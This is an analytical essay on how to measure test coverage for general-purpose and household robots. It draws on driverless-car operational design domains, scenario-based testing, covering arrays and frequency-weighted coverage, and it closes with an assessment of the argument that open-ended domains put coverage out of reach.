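# Test coverage for general-purpose robots that work in open-ended environments

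## Operational design domains and scenario testing

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many tasks, given in ordinary language, in places nobody set up for it, such as a stranger's kitchen, a stockroom or a hospital corridor. Before it works near people, its maker needs some reason to believe that it will not injure anyone, harm animals or damage property. Tests usually provide that reason. Their value depends on their coverage, meaning the share of a defined set of situations that they have exercised, and therefore on how the set is defined.

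Makers of driverless cars have the most developed method of testing for open-ended environments. They write down the conditions in which they intend the car to drive, derive test scenarios from them, and keep the car out of any other conditions. People disagree about whether the details of this method can work for a general-purpose robot.

### The domain of a driverless car

An operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The term and this wording come from SAE J3016, the driving automation vocabulary maintained by the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, repeats the wording. The conditions can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular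 traffic or road features.

J3016 also sorts automated driving into levels. A Level 4 car drives itself inside its ODD and can stop safely without a human taking over. A Level 5 car's ODD has no limits.

Robotaxis are the familiar Level 4 case. They work inside a geofence, a boundary on a map that the operator does not let the car cross. The format for writing the rest comes from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's standard 34503. A maker describes the scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and signs), the environmental conditions (weather, light, data connection) and the dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). For each attribute the maker then includes it, excludes it or attaches a condition. With some of ISO's own example figures, a robotaxi's domain might read:

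- Streets: all public roads inside the geofence, except those with tram tracks.
- Speed: up to 70 km/h in the dry and up to 40 km/h in rain.
- Weather: rain below 2.5 mm an hour, no snow.
- Hours: 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

The car or its dispatcher can check each of these conditions while the car is driving. That matters because, under guidance from the University of York, a maker should show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. For a car, the safe state is usually to be stable and stopped, perhaps on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) calls this a minimal risk condition.

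Even a car's operational design domain (ODD) is incomplete. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the car will work, and concedes that in practice no ODD covers everything in the target. A robotaxi will eventually meet something its ODD leaves out, such as a runaway horse. The maker relies on the ODD to keep such encounters rare and on the fallback (what the system does when it is not allowed to continue) to handle them.

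### From the domain to a list of tests

A scenario describes a course of events. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies that it may rain, for example, and a scenario adds what each actor does in the rain. Engineers write scenarios at several levels of detail, and three matter most here. One example of a scenario is a pedestrian walking into the road from behind a parked van.

The abstract scenario describes the events and how they relate, without numbers. For example, a robotaxi drives along a city street, and a pedestrian hidden by a van at the kerb steps out in front of it. The logical scenario gives each quantity a range. The taxi travels at 20 to 50 km/h, rain falls at 0 to 2.5 mm an hour, and the pedestrian appears 5 to 60 metres ahead, walking at 0.5 to 3 metres a second. The domain restricts these ranges by allowing no rain above 40 km/h. The concrete scenario fixes every value,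 such as a taxi speed of 40 km/h, rain at 1 mm an hour, and a pedestrian 25 metres ahead walking at 1.5 metres a second. Only the concrete scenario can be run as a test, on a track or in a simulator.

The scenario also needs a pass criterion. Suppose the taxi must stop before it reaches the pedestrian, and that it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road. It travels 5.6 metres before braking and 12.3 metres while braking, about 18 metres in total, and passes with 7 metres to spare. If the pedestrian is only 10 metres away, the same taxi, braking just as well, reaches them at about 32 km/h. Either the criterion fails the taxi for a collision that its braking could not have prevented, or it has to measure something else, such as whether the taxi had already slowed down beside the van. Someone has to decide what a careful driver would have done. For a car, engineers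 can make that decision once and apply it to thousands of variants, because the task is always driving.

ISO describes how to derive a list of tests from an operational design domain (ODD). The maker analyses the ODD to get a first set of scenarios, picks behaviours for the car from a library (including bad ones, to see how the system responds), adds the behaviour of other road users, and refines the result into concrete test cases. The tests cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary, and outside it, where the right response may be to refuse to start. The maker then compares the whole set with the ODD to find gaps. This procedure relies on the assumption that the scenarios a vehicle may meet are a function of its ODD, which is how ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, treats them.

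The list of scenarios is still far too long to run in full. O'Malley (2023), in *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, a thesis at Arizona State University, assumes that the number of testable driving scenarios is effectively infinite. O'Malley uses the ODD and a list of the manoeuvres the car can perform to choose a standard set of scenarios, so that a regulator can compare cars with the same ODD, and a partly random set, so that a developer cannot tune the car to it. O'Malley tried the selection method on an existing database of scenarios and left trials on a physical vehicle to later work.

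Machine learning makes it harder to define what counts as a pass. When ordinary software fails a test, an engineer can repair the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line and will always get some inputs wrong. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore treats test results for learned systems as statistics, which makes the mix of tests as important as their number. In its example, a classifier recognises cats 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. A customer would care about accuracy on the actual mix, which in Germany is about three dogs to four cats and gives 90.7%.

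For a learned system, the criterion becomes a target error rate, at a chosen confidence level, over tests in which conditions occur as often as they do in real use. A robotaxi company can estimate those frequencies because it knows its operating zone and can count the rainy hours and the pedestrians there.

### Robots that take instructions

Much research on robot testing assumes that the robot has a known job. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers, uses a restaurant robot as its running example and lists eleven functions for it, with requirements for each. For example, the robot must clean a surface by moving its arm along a grid path while holding a sponge, and it must drive to predefined locations at no more than 0.8 metres a second without crashing into people. The survey describes a test case as having a precondition, an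 input, an expected outcome and a postcondition, with the expected outcomes taken from the list of functions.

General-purpose robots do not come with such a list. They run on a robot policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and a person's instructions into movements. Nobody codes the movements line by line. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who set a series of challenge tasks for humanoids explains that a person usually steers the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

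The most discussed kind of policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers make one by training a large model, already trained on images and text, to output actions. Anthropic describes VLAs as pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that by February 2026 VLAs and other large pretrained models had become the default for robots that handle objects, although developers still got the best results on harder tasks by training the models further on those specific tasks. A robot's manufacturer may use a policy trained by another company. For example, Robot.com's wheeled humanoid for kitchens and warehouses runs on Physical Intelligence's AI, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*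 (Popa, 2026).

With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the user's instructions replace the function list. The robot receives "Wipe the table" and "clean up whatever he knocked over" through the same channel, but the second does not specify what the liquid is, whether there is broken glass in it, or whether the child who spilled it is still sitting there. No engineer defined an expected outcome for that instruction in advance, so a tester has to invent both the instruction and the standard for judging the response.

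Most humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 went to factories, research laboratories and education, according to analysts' estimates in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Home use is at an earlier stage. The start-up Tau Robotics now sends humanoids to clean for selected applicants in San Francisco, but a person steers each robot from a central location with help from AI, Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.

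### What a robot's domain has to include

A car's ODD can leave out the task because the task is always driving. ISO and SAE International define the "dynamic driving task" as steering, speed control, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. They exclude the choice of destination, so a new destination changes the route but not the task. A general-purpose robot's ODD has to include its tasks, because a new task can change the hazards even when the room, the light and the robot stay the same. For example, taking a tray out of the oven involves different hazards from putting plates away.

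The objects a robot handles also complicate its operational design domain (ODD). A car has to avoid most objects, and often needs to know little more than where they are and how they move. A robot has to pick objects up, so their weight, sharpness, temperature and contents affect whether someone gets hurt. Under ISO's format, a maker that includes a zone in an ODD commits to everything inside it except what the maker explicitly excludes. That is manageable for a business district, but a maker that listed "domestic kitchens" would be committing to the knife block, the gas hob and any child crawling on the floor.

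A robotaxi stays safe largely by keeping its distance from pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a robot that hands over a cup or helps somebody out of a chair is meant to make contact. Its domain would also have to describe whom it may touch, where on the body, and what state of health or balance that person may be in.

Unlike a car, which leaves the road much as it found it, a robot changes the place in which it works next. It might mop a floor and then carry a pan across it while it is wet, or leave a drawer open at the height of a toddler's head. In Chur and colleagues' terms, the postcondition of one task becomes the precondition of the next, so a robot can pass a test of each task from a tidy start and still be dangerous when it does several in a row. Small differences in state can also matter. Rivière and Denain list a nearly full dishwasher and dried-on food among the variations that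 remained a problem even for the household skills that transferred best to new homes.

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York found that the car industry's definitions of the operational design domain varied too much to rely on. They proposed a broader concept, the context of safe operation, which combines three descriptions. The operational domain model covers the surroundings and any limits on time and place. The operating scenarios are the actions and events through which the system pursues its goals. The autonomous capabilities are what the system can sense, understand, decide and do by itself. Analysts look for hazards where the three interact, since whether a failed sensor is dangerous depends on what the robot is doing and what is near it.

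Osborne and Hawkins begin with a crude model of the environment (things that move, things that do not) and add detail only when a safety analysis calls for it, repeating the process after each design decision. They reject cataloguing every conceivable object with its size, colour and texture. Their example is a robot that carries small packages around a university office building, with stairs and toilets off limits. For the single scenario "robot follows its planned path", they list twelve complications, including a blind corner, a transparent door, a flat battery and too little light. Any of these may occur together, which allows up to 4,096 combinations.

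The method found real hazards. The analysts identified three objects that the chosen sensors had trouble with: a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. In laboratory trials, no single sensor detected all three under all lighting conditions. The analysis also showed that at 11 lux or below, with the lamps out, the robot would be effectively blind if its infrared camera failed, so the designers knew to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera.

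Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have tried the approach only once, on one robot doing one job in one building. They warn that a complete definition for a complex open-world environment could be intractable. A robot that takes open instructions adds a further difficulty, because an analyst who doesn't know what the next task will be has no basis for deciding which details to leave out. The York method keeps the definition small because the task is known. The analysts could ignore what the packages contained and what the furniture was made of until a delivery hazard made those details relevant. They also built the first safety requirements around a minimum separation from objects and people, which suits a delivery robot but is useless for one that has to help a person stand up.

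ISO wrote its standard mainly for cars at Levels 3 and 4, which operate only within specified limits. A robot sold for any home and any request is more like a Level 5 car, which has no such limits, but the robot's list of tasks is also open-ended. Engineers can still put the robot in a hundred kitchens, give it a thousand instructions and count the accidents. Without a specified domain, however, they can't test it at the domain's boundary or check how well the hundred kitchens represent the domain, so it is unclear what the tests can show.

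## What test coverage measures

Engineers mostly measure coverage against one of four sets: a list of scenarios, the attributes in the operational design domain (ODD), combinations of a few factors at a time, or situations that occur in real use, weighted by their frequency. The same tests can cover all of one set and almost none of another.

The maker of a hypothetical household robot describes each test by twenty factors, each with five possible values. The floor may be carpet, dry tile, wet tile, a loose rug or tile with toys on it. The nearest person may be a standing adult, a seated adult, someone with a walking frame or a crawling child, or there may be nobody. The gripper may hold a mug, a knife, a glass jug, a pan of hot oil or nothing. The other seventeen factors include the lighting, the pets and the wording of the instruction. The twenty factors allow 5^20 combinations, about 95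 trillion.

### Scenarios on a list

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of scenarios run divided by the number on a list. If the maker of the household robot lists fifty scenarios and runs them all, its coverage is 100%. If the list instead contains all 95 trillion combinations, the same fifty tests cover one in every 1.9 trillion. Running the whole list at one test a second would take about three million years.

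Full coverage of a list of scenarios shows that the maker ran the tests it planned. This is quite useful if experienced people wrote the list and each scenario stands for a known hazard, but it doesn't show how the robot will behave in a situation that nobody listed. A maker can also raise the coverage percentage by shortening the list.

Software can generate the list instead. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, present an open-source tool that does this for simulated robots, and they ask how anyone can define meaningful coverage when the space of scenarios is "effectively unbounded". Their formula is:

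coverage = (|C| / |V|) × 100%

Here |C| is the number of concrete scenarios in the test campaign, and |V| is the number of valid scenarios. To build V, the tester lists options for the robot's settings, surroundings and tasks, combines them in every possible way, and removes combinations that make no sense, such as one where obstacles cut off the destination. The tester also has to divide anything continuous, such as a distance, into steps or sample it, so that V is finite.

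V contains only what somebody decided to model, so the formula leaves out the rest of the unbounded space. Pasch and colleagues distinguish the physical world from the representation of it that they test. If a tester adds three types of floor to the options, the coverage of tests already run falls, and deleting them raises it again, but neither change affects how safe the robot is. Because the denominator is written down, other engineers can object to it. Pasch and colleagues give no coverage percentage for their own tests.

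Those tests are still among the largest on a robot. A simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot running standard navigation software, drove through five indoor maps, one based on a real university building. The tool generated 5,480 configurations by varying the routes, obstacles, sensor faults and a software setting, and ran each one twenty times. A computing cluster finished all the runs, over 100,000 of them covering 1,873 km of simulated driving, in about seven hours.

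In the 1,872 configurations meant to test safety, most of the difficulty came from boxes on or near the robot's planned path, some of which appeared only one or two metres in front of it. A run failed if the robot came closer to a box than a minimum separation, which included the 5 cm it needs to stop from full speed, so it could fail without touching anything. The robot stayed far enough away in 61% of the runs that Pasch and colleagues counted. Of the 10,065 failed runs, 9,463 (94%) were in configurations where every run failed, typically ones with many boxes or a box that appeared suddenly. Little of this failure was due to chance, so an engineer would have learned more from testing new configurations than from repeating the old ones.

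Repeating runs mattered much more in the robustness tests, where the laser scanner lost readings or returned noisy ones. The robot failed 17% of those runs, and only a third of the failures came from configurations that failed every time. Running each configuration once would have missed many of those that failed only sometimes. Twenty runs can separate a configuration that nearly always fails from one that nearly always works, which is what Pasch and colleagues wanted, but they are too few to reliably find rarer failures. A robot with a 5% chance of hurting someone on each run has a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without hurting anyone.

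The 94% figure also has a problem. Twenty runs of each of the 1,872 configurations should total 37,440, but the reported successes and failures add up to only 25,966. Pasch and colleagues excluded runs that failed at startup because they considered those failures unrelated to the navigation software, and these exclusions presumably account for the missing 31%. The tests also did not involve picking up objects, and Pasch and colleagues note that they used a single robot in surroundings where little moved and have yet to compare the simulations with real driving.

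### Attributes of the domain

A maker can instead count how many of the ODD's attributes, or their listed values, appear in at least one test. The household robot has twenty factors with five values each, and five tests are enough to cover all 100 values. The first test uses the first value of every factor, the second uses the second value, and so on.

This measure shows the maker at once what the tests left out, such as a wet floor, so the maker can add it. Regulators can use the measure too. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) starts from a proposed framework for approving automated vehicles, which requires test scenarios to adequately cover the ODD. Engineers often take those scenarios from recorded driving, so the paper presents metrics for checking whether the recordings contain everything relevant.

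But in five tests, each value is combined with only one value of each other factor. The maker could test the robot near the crawling child on dry carpet, and near the hot oil with nobody about, then report that it had exercised 100% of the attributes without ever testing the child and the oil together. Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *What to Test Next*, found a similar problem with AI models that interpret driving scenes. Many slices of the ODD (sets of conditions such as rain at night) had no tests at all, which made the measured failure rates unreliable. They propose a rule for choosing the next slice to test, which favours slices that are rare and little tested, and those that resemble slices where the model has already failed.

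### Combinations of a few factors

The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all combinations of values of any t factors that appear in at least one test. For example, 2-way coverage counts pairs of values from different factors. Using a small t is a compromise between covering single values, which is too easy, and covering complete combinations of all the factors, which is impossible.

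In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols allow eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: Windows with Intel and IPv4, Windows with AMD and IPv6, Linux with Intel and IPv6, and Linux with AMD and IPv4. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers three pairs.

The household robot's twenty factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 possible pairs of values, for a total of 4,750 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 of these, one for each pair of factors. Covering all of them takes at least 25 tests, because a test can include only one of the 25 pairs of values for any two factors. In practice, a few dozen tests are enough. Covering all 142,500 triples of values takes at least 125 tests, and more likely a few hundred.

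The table shows what fifty tests achieve if the maker chooses them so that every pair occurs.

| Denominator | Size | Covered by fifty tests |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own list | 50 | 100% |
| Single values | 100 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 4,750 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 142,500 | 40% at most |
| Combinations of four values | 3,028,125 | 8% at most |
| Combinations of all twenty | 95 trillion | 1 in 1.9 trillion |

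Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines it as a table with N rows (the tests) and k columns (the factors), in which any t columns contain every combination of t values at least once. Finding the smallest array is computationally very hard, so testing tools produce one that is nearly as small.

### The hope that few factors matter

Covering every pair or triple would be enough if failures never depended on more than two or three factors. For ordinary software there is evidence of something close to that. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies:

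- Of 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to judge, tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws. The most complex failure required four conditions.
- In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.
- For the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that led to wrong plans or to no plan, but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

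In all the software they reviewed, failures involved at most four to six factors. Kuhn and colleagues published a later breakdown for a web server in 2009, in which roughly 40% of failures involved a single value, another 30% involved two, and almost 90% involved three or fewer. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where this research began, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualifier "within reason". Six-way coverage of the household robot would take at least 15,625 tests. That is a lot to run in a real kitchen, but RoboVAST ran several times as many simulations in an afternoon.

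None of those programs was a learned robot policy, and the rule may not hold for learned policies. Programmers write conditions that refer to a few variables, and NIST's example of a two-factor fault, "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", resembles such a condition. A neural network computes each movement from all the pixels and words it receives, and nothing in that computation limits a failure to six factors. A few factors may still matter most, but experiments on learned policies would have to establish that.

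Pairwise tests can miss a two-factor failure that happens only some of the time. The argument for covering arrays depends on a faulty combination failing in every test that includes it. Suppose that a crawling child and a pan of hot oil together give the household robot a 10% chance of spilling the oil. In fifty tests each pair occurs about twice, so there is an 81% chance that the robot spills nothing in either test, in which case its maker would report complete pairwise coverage and no accidents.

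Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events. Many of a household robot's hazards, such as a freshly mopped floor, depend on what happened earlier. A tester can add "the previous task" as a factor, but then has to decide how many earlier tasks to include.

Continuous quantities are also difficult to cover, because a covering array can contain only a small number of values for each factor. The tester therefore divides distances, weights and angles into bins and assumes that one value represents the whole bin. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, found that assumption wrong for a simulated surgical robot. The robot had to withdraw a needle from an eye through a small entry port, and each starting position was defined by two angles and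 a depth. The researchers divided the feasible positions into 5,075 cells and ran a test from every one, so the tests covered every combination of the three factors. The robot failed 458 of these tests, in three different ways.

Other tests of the same robot revealed four more ways it could fail. A genetic search, which uses the results of earlier tests to concentrate on positions where failure is likely, found all seven, although each run visited only about 12% of the cells on average. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it had 18,412 tests in total against 5,075 and started with hints from earlier experiments. But random testing, with the same number of tests as the search and no hints, found six while visiting about half the cells in each run. Two needle positions in the same cell can evidently lead to different failures.

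Smaller bins would help, but their number multiplies with every added factor. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore proposes replacing bins with a model of the probability that the vehicle meets its safety requirements at every point of the space. Each point is then classed as safe, unsafe or still unknown.

Covering more combinations doesn't help with a factor or value that is missing from the list. An example from ordinary software is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Kuhn and colleagues count as a one-factor failure. The software failed to convert a number because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. Tests run only at Ariane 4's speeds could have covered every pair, triple and six-way combination without finding the fault. Similarly, if the household robot's maker never thought of glass hobs that stay hot after the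 light goes out, the covering array will not include them, whatever the value of t.

### Situations weighted by real use

All the measures so far give common and rare situations equal weight. In RoboVAST's safety tests, for example, a corridor where a box suddenly appears in the robot's way counts as much as an empty one, so the 61% success rate doesn't predict how often the robot would succeed in a real building.

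Test coverage can be weighted by the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Coverage is then the probability that the next situation is of a kind that the tests include. If 60% of a robot's jobs are tidying, 30% are washing up and 10% are cooking, tests of tidying and cooking cover 70% of its profile.

This comes closest to what a customer would want to know, which is how often the robot will face something that its maker never tried. The obvious objection is that nobody can know the probability of kinds that nobody has seen. It is nevertheless possible to estimate their total. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is:

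(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If a maker has recorded 10,000 household situations and 150 kinds turned up only once, the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is about 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%. This works because any of the 10,000 situations could have come last. The last one would have been new only if no other situation was of the same kind, which is true of 150 of them.

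A robot that did forty jobs a day would at first meet about four new kinds of job a week. The maker must also subtract any kinds it has seen but left out of its tests. If those make up another 3% of observations, the tests cover roughly 95.5% of the profile.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent samples of the situations the robot will face in use. Ten thousand situations recorded in twenty flats in one city are evidence of what the robot will face on its next job in those flats, but much weaker evidence of what it will face on its first job in a farmhouse.

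The estimate also depends heavily on how the maker sorts observations into kinds. Sorting them only by room gives an estimate of 0%, because every kind will have turned up many times, while recording the exact position of every object gives 100%, because no two observations will match. In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024), engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox trained a model to reconstruct driving scenarios and used what it had learned to group similar ones. This makes the sorting less arbitrary, but the model's groups may not match the types of situation a person would recognise, and scenes that look alike to the model may differ greatly in danger.

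The estimate also does not measure how severe a failure would be. The unseen 1.5% might consist of oddly shaped mugs or include a child hiding in the washing machine. A kind of situation that occurs once in a million jobs adds almost nothing to coverage, even if the robot would kill somebody in it.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn a similar idea into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They use the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random stickers a collector must draw to complete an album. They add an imaginary type of driving scenario to the known ones, with a frequency they choose, and simulate random draws until every type has come up. They repeat this many times to find how many draws are enough in 95% of cases. Under their rule, a company may stop once it has collected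 more data than that without meeting a new type.

When the imaginary type made up one scenario in 1,000, three of the four traffic mixes needed about 3,000 observations. When it made up one in 100,000, they needed more than 330,000. The fourth mix represented city driving and included known types as rare as one in 10,000, so it needed about 46,000 even at the easiest setting. Three of the four mixes were invented, and the method does not rule out types rarer than the imaginary one. Many such types together could still be common, and the Good-Turing estimate measures their combined frequency.

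### Models of a whole domain

Nuro, which develops self-driving software, works in a bounded domain, where it can directly count how often each category of driving scenario occurs. According to the trade publication Verdict, Nuro measures a failure rate for each category, weights it by the category's frequency in the region where the vehicles will drive, and compares the weighted average with a minimum standard for deployment. The unit is miles per critical disengagement, which is the distance between serious failures of the automated driving.

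The weight given to each driving condition can change the assessment of a vehicle. Suppose a vehicle has one serious failure every 10,000 miles on ordinary streets and one every 1,000 miles around roadworks. It would average about 5,300 miles between failures in a town where roadworks make up 10% of the driving, and about 3,600 where they make up 20%.

Nuro also creates tests for conditions that its existing tests miss. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), an article on validating the company's ODD, shows an artificial scene that software generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. This works when somebody knows about the gap, and Nuro can find gaps by comparing its tests with the conditions listed in a written ODD. RoboVAST's formula also requires such a list of conditions, but Nuro can check its list against traffic on the roads where it operates.

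Wiesbrock, whose cat-and-dog example showed that measured accuracy depends on the mix of tests, proposes modelling the entire ODD as a probability distribution. The engineer first writes a structured catalogue of what can occur in the domain. The catalogue divides all possible situations into classes, each of which receives a probability. Because there can be millions of probabilities, too many to enter by hand, the engineer enters only how common each feature is by itself and how features depend on one another (fewer pedestrians when it rains, for instance), and an algorithm calculates the class probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a driverless train, modelling the tracks, signals and weather.

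A computer can draw tests in proportion to real use, and the tester can use ordinary statistics to work out how many to run. If a system fails once in 2,000 situations and its maker wants to show that it fails less than once in 1,000, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests. A covering array of the same size would not work, because it includes rare combinations far more often than they occur, so its failure rate would not match the rate in real use. A company that already has results from such an array can reweight them, provided that it has tested every class that matters.

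Wiesbrock also proposes dividing the classes until any two situations in a class are about equally likely to make the system fail. This criterion would answer the complaint that kinds are arbitrary, and it would have led Jiang and colleagues to split some of their cells. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly apply it systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

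An average over the whole domain can hide a group of people for whom the system is dangerous. In Wiesbrock's example, a train must fail to detect a person on the track no more than once in 100 million cases. It meets that limit on average but fails to detect people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. The remedy is to group the cases by one feature, such as skin colour, and require the system to pass within each group. A robot maker could do the same for toddlers or people who use a walking frame, but would need a full set of tests for every group.

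Cataloguing a household robot's tasks would be the hard part. Its profile depends on what its owners ask for, and they will probably ask for more once they see what it can do, so frequencies recorded in the first month may be wrong by the sixth. Any task missing from the catalogue has a probability of zero in the model, so the computer will never select it as a test.

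## The argument that coverage is out of reach

The fifty tests of the hypothetical household robot reached one in 1.9 trillion of the combinations on its maker's list, and the list itself left things out. Some engineers conclude that running more tests would not help. They tend to make the case in passing, on the way to proposing something else, but put together it has four premises:

1. A general-purpose robot is useful only if its domain stays open.
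2. An open domain multiplies tasks, surroundings and histories without limit.
3. Any finite set of tests reaches a vanishing share of that domain.
4. Safety in the tested cases does not establish safety in the untested ones.

Therefore, scenario tests cannot support a claim that the robot is safe.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Crash tests do not show that a car will protect its driver in every crash, but passing them is still a reason to prefer a car. The conclusion would follow only if the untested cases differed so much from the tested ones that a pass gave almost no evidence about them. Experiments with robots in new homes can show whether the cases differ that much, which can't be inferred from the size of the domain.

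### Who needs an open domain

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, holds the first premise. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the interviewer asked why engineers can't simply define a robot's operating envelope better. Lee answered that a home humanoid's value "depends on operating in uncontrolled environments", and that one safe only around healthy adults, in standardised rooms and under well-defined conditions would not really be "a domestic humanoid at all". Factory engineers can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people in it, but a home contains elderly residents, children, visitors, pets, clutter and tight spaces. Lee regards these as the baseline rather than edge cases.

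Lee still sees a use for tests. The interview is about a revision of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and one of Lee's complaints is that the standard lacks test methods for hazards that arise between a robot and the people around it. Lee wants makers to show that a robot is safe for the full range of people it will meet, and wants older adults, who are often the intended users, to help decide whose way of walking counts as normal.

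Lee's examples are all of places and people, not tasks. A robot vacuum already works among children, pets and clutter, so the openness Lee defends may not be the kind that makes a robot hard to test.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that open-ended instructions create "an effectively infinite functional space". A domain can be infinite, or nearly so, in at least four ways, and a tester can address each one differently.

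A tester cannot try every value of a continuous variable, such as a mug's distance from the edge of a table. This is also true for factory arms, but they are still considered testable because an arm that can pick up a mug 10 cm from the edge can almost always pick it up at 10.1 cm. Untested values are a problem only where behaviour changes abruptly between neighbouring values, as it did with the simulated needle robot that Jiang and colleagues tested.

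A robot's environment can have too many combinations of factors to test them all. The household robot's 95 trillion combinations are finite, and t-way coverage makes them manageable if each failure depends on only a few factors, but the tester still has to know what the factors are. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, and its arm never touches the pitcher, but moving the lamp pulls the pitcher off the table. A tester who listed "lamp" and "pitcher" as factors could test that pair many times without ever looping the cord around the handle.

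An open-ended environment can contain kinds of situation that nobody can list in advance. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), who worked on automated driving at the car supplier Bosch, define an open context as surroundings with infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects, which no specification can fully express. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) similarly consider it infeasible to list the common-sense rules a home robot would need, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater, not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and not mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. Without a complete list, testers can't calculate what share of the possible kinds of situation their tests cover, although they can still use the Good-Turing method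 to estimate how often unlisted kinds occur.

Finally, the environment can change. Poddey and colleagues point out that new characteristics appear after a product's release, so a maker has to keep checking its assumptions for as long as people use the product. In a home, for example, a baby may learn to crawl or the owner may buy a different cooker. Lee adds that the robot causes some of the changes itself, since it alters what people do, which in turn alters what it perceives and does next. An owner who finds that the robot clears up may start leaving knives on the playroom floor.

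More computing power makes the problem of values and combinations easier. It helps much less with kinds that nobody has listed and with change, and these two problems best support the phrase "without limit" in the second premise.

### A vacuum cleaner in any home and a cook in one kitchen

Two imaginary robots help to show whether open-ended environments or open-ended tasks put test coverage out of reach. One only vacuums but works in any home, while the other works in only one kitchen but accepts any instruction.

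The vacuum cleaner's domain is unbounded in all four ways. Its maker cannot list all the rugs, cables, toys and pets it will encounter, and the homes change after the sale. If the four-premise argument were sound as it stands, tests could not support a claim that this robot is safe, which is hard to believe of a light, slow machine that stays on the floor, cannot grasp anything and does much the same thing everywhere. It could trip somebody, catch the hair of a person lying on the carpet, fall down the stairs, pull down a lamp by its cord or catch fire while charging. An engineer can test for each of these hazards without knowing which homes the robot will enter, because an unfamiliar object rarely gives such a machine a new way to hurt anyone.

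Companies have sold robot vacuums since the early 2000s to people whose homes they have never seen. This history shows that a maker can sell a robot for use in many homes without first listing them all. It is weaker evidence about accidents, since a bruised ankle or a broken vase is seldom publicly recorded. It also applies poorly to stronger machines. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) groups robot vacuums with robot mowers as limited systems. A mower's task is just as narrow as a vacuum's, but its blades make an unexpected foot or hedgehog on the lawn much more serious than an unexpected sock on the carpet.

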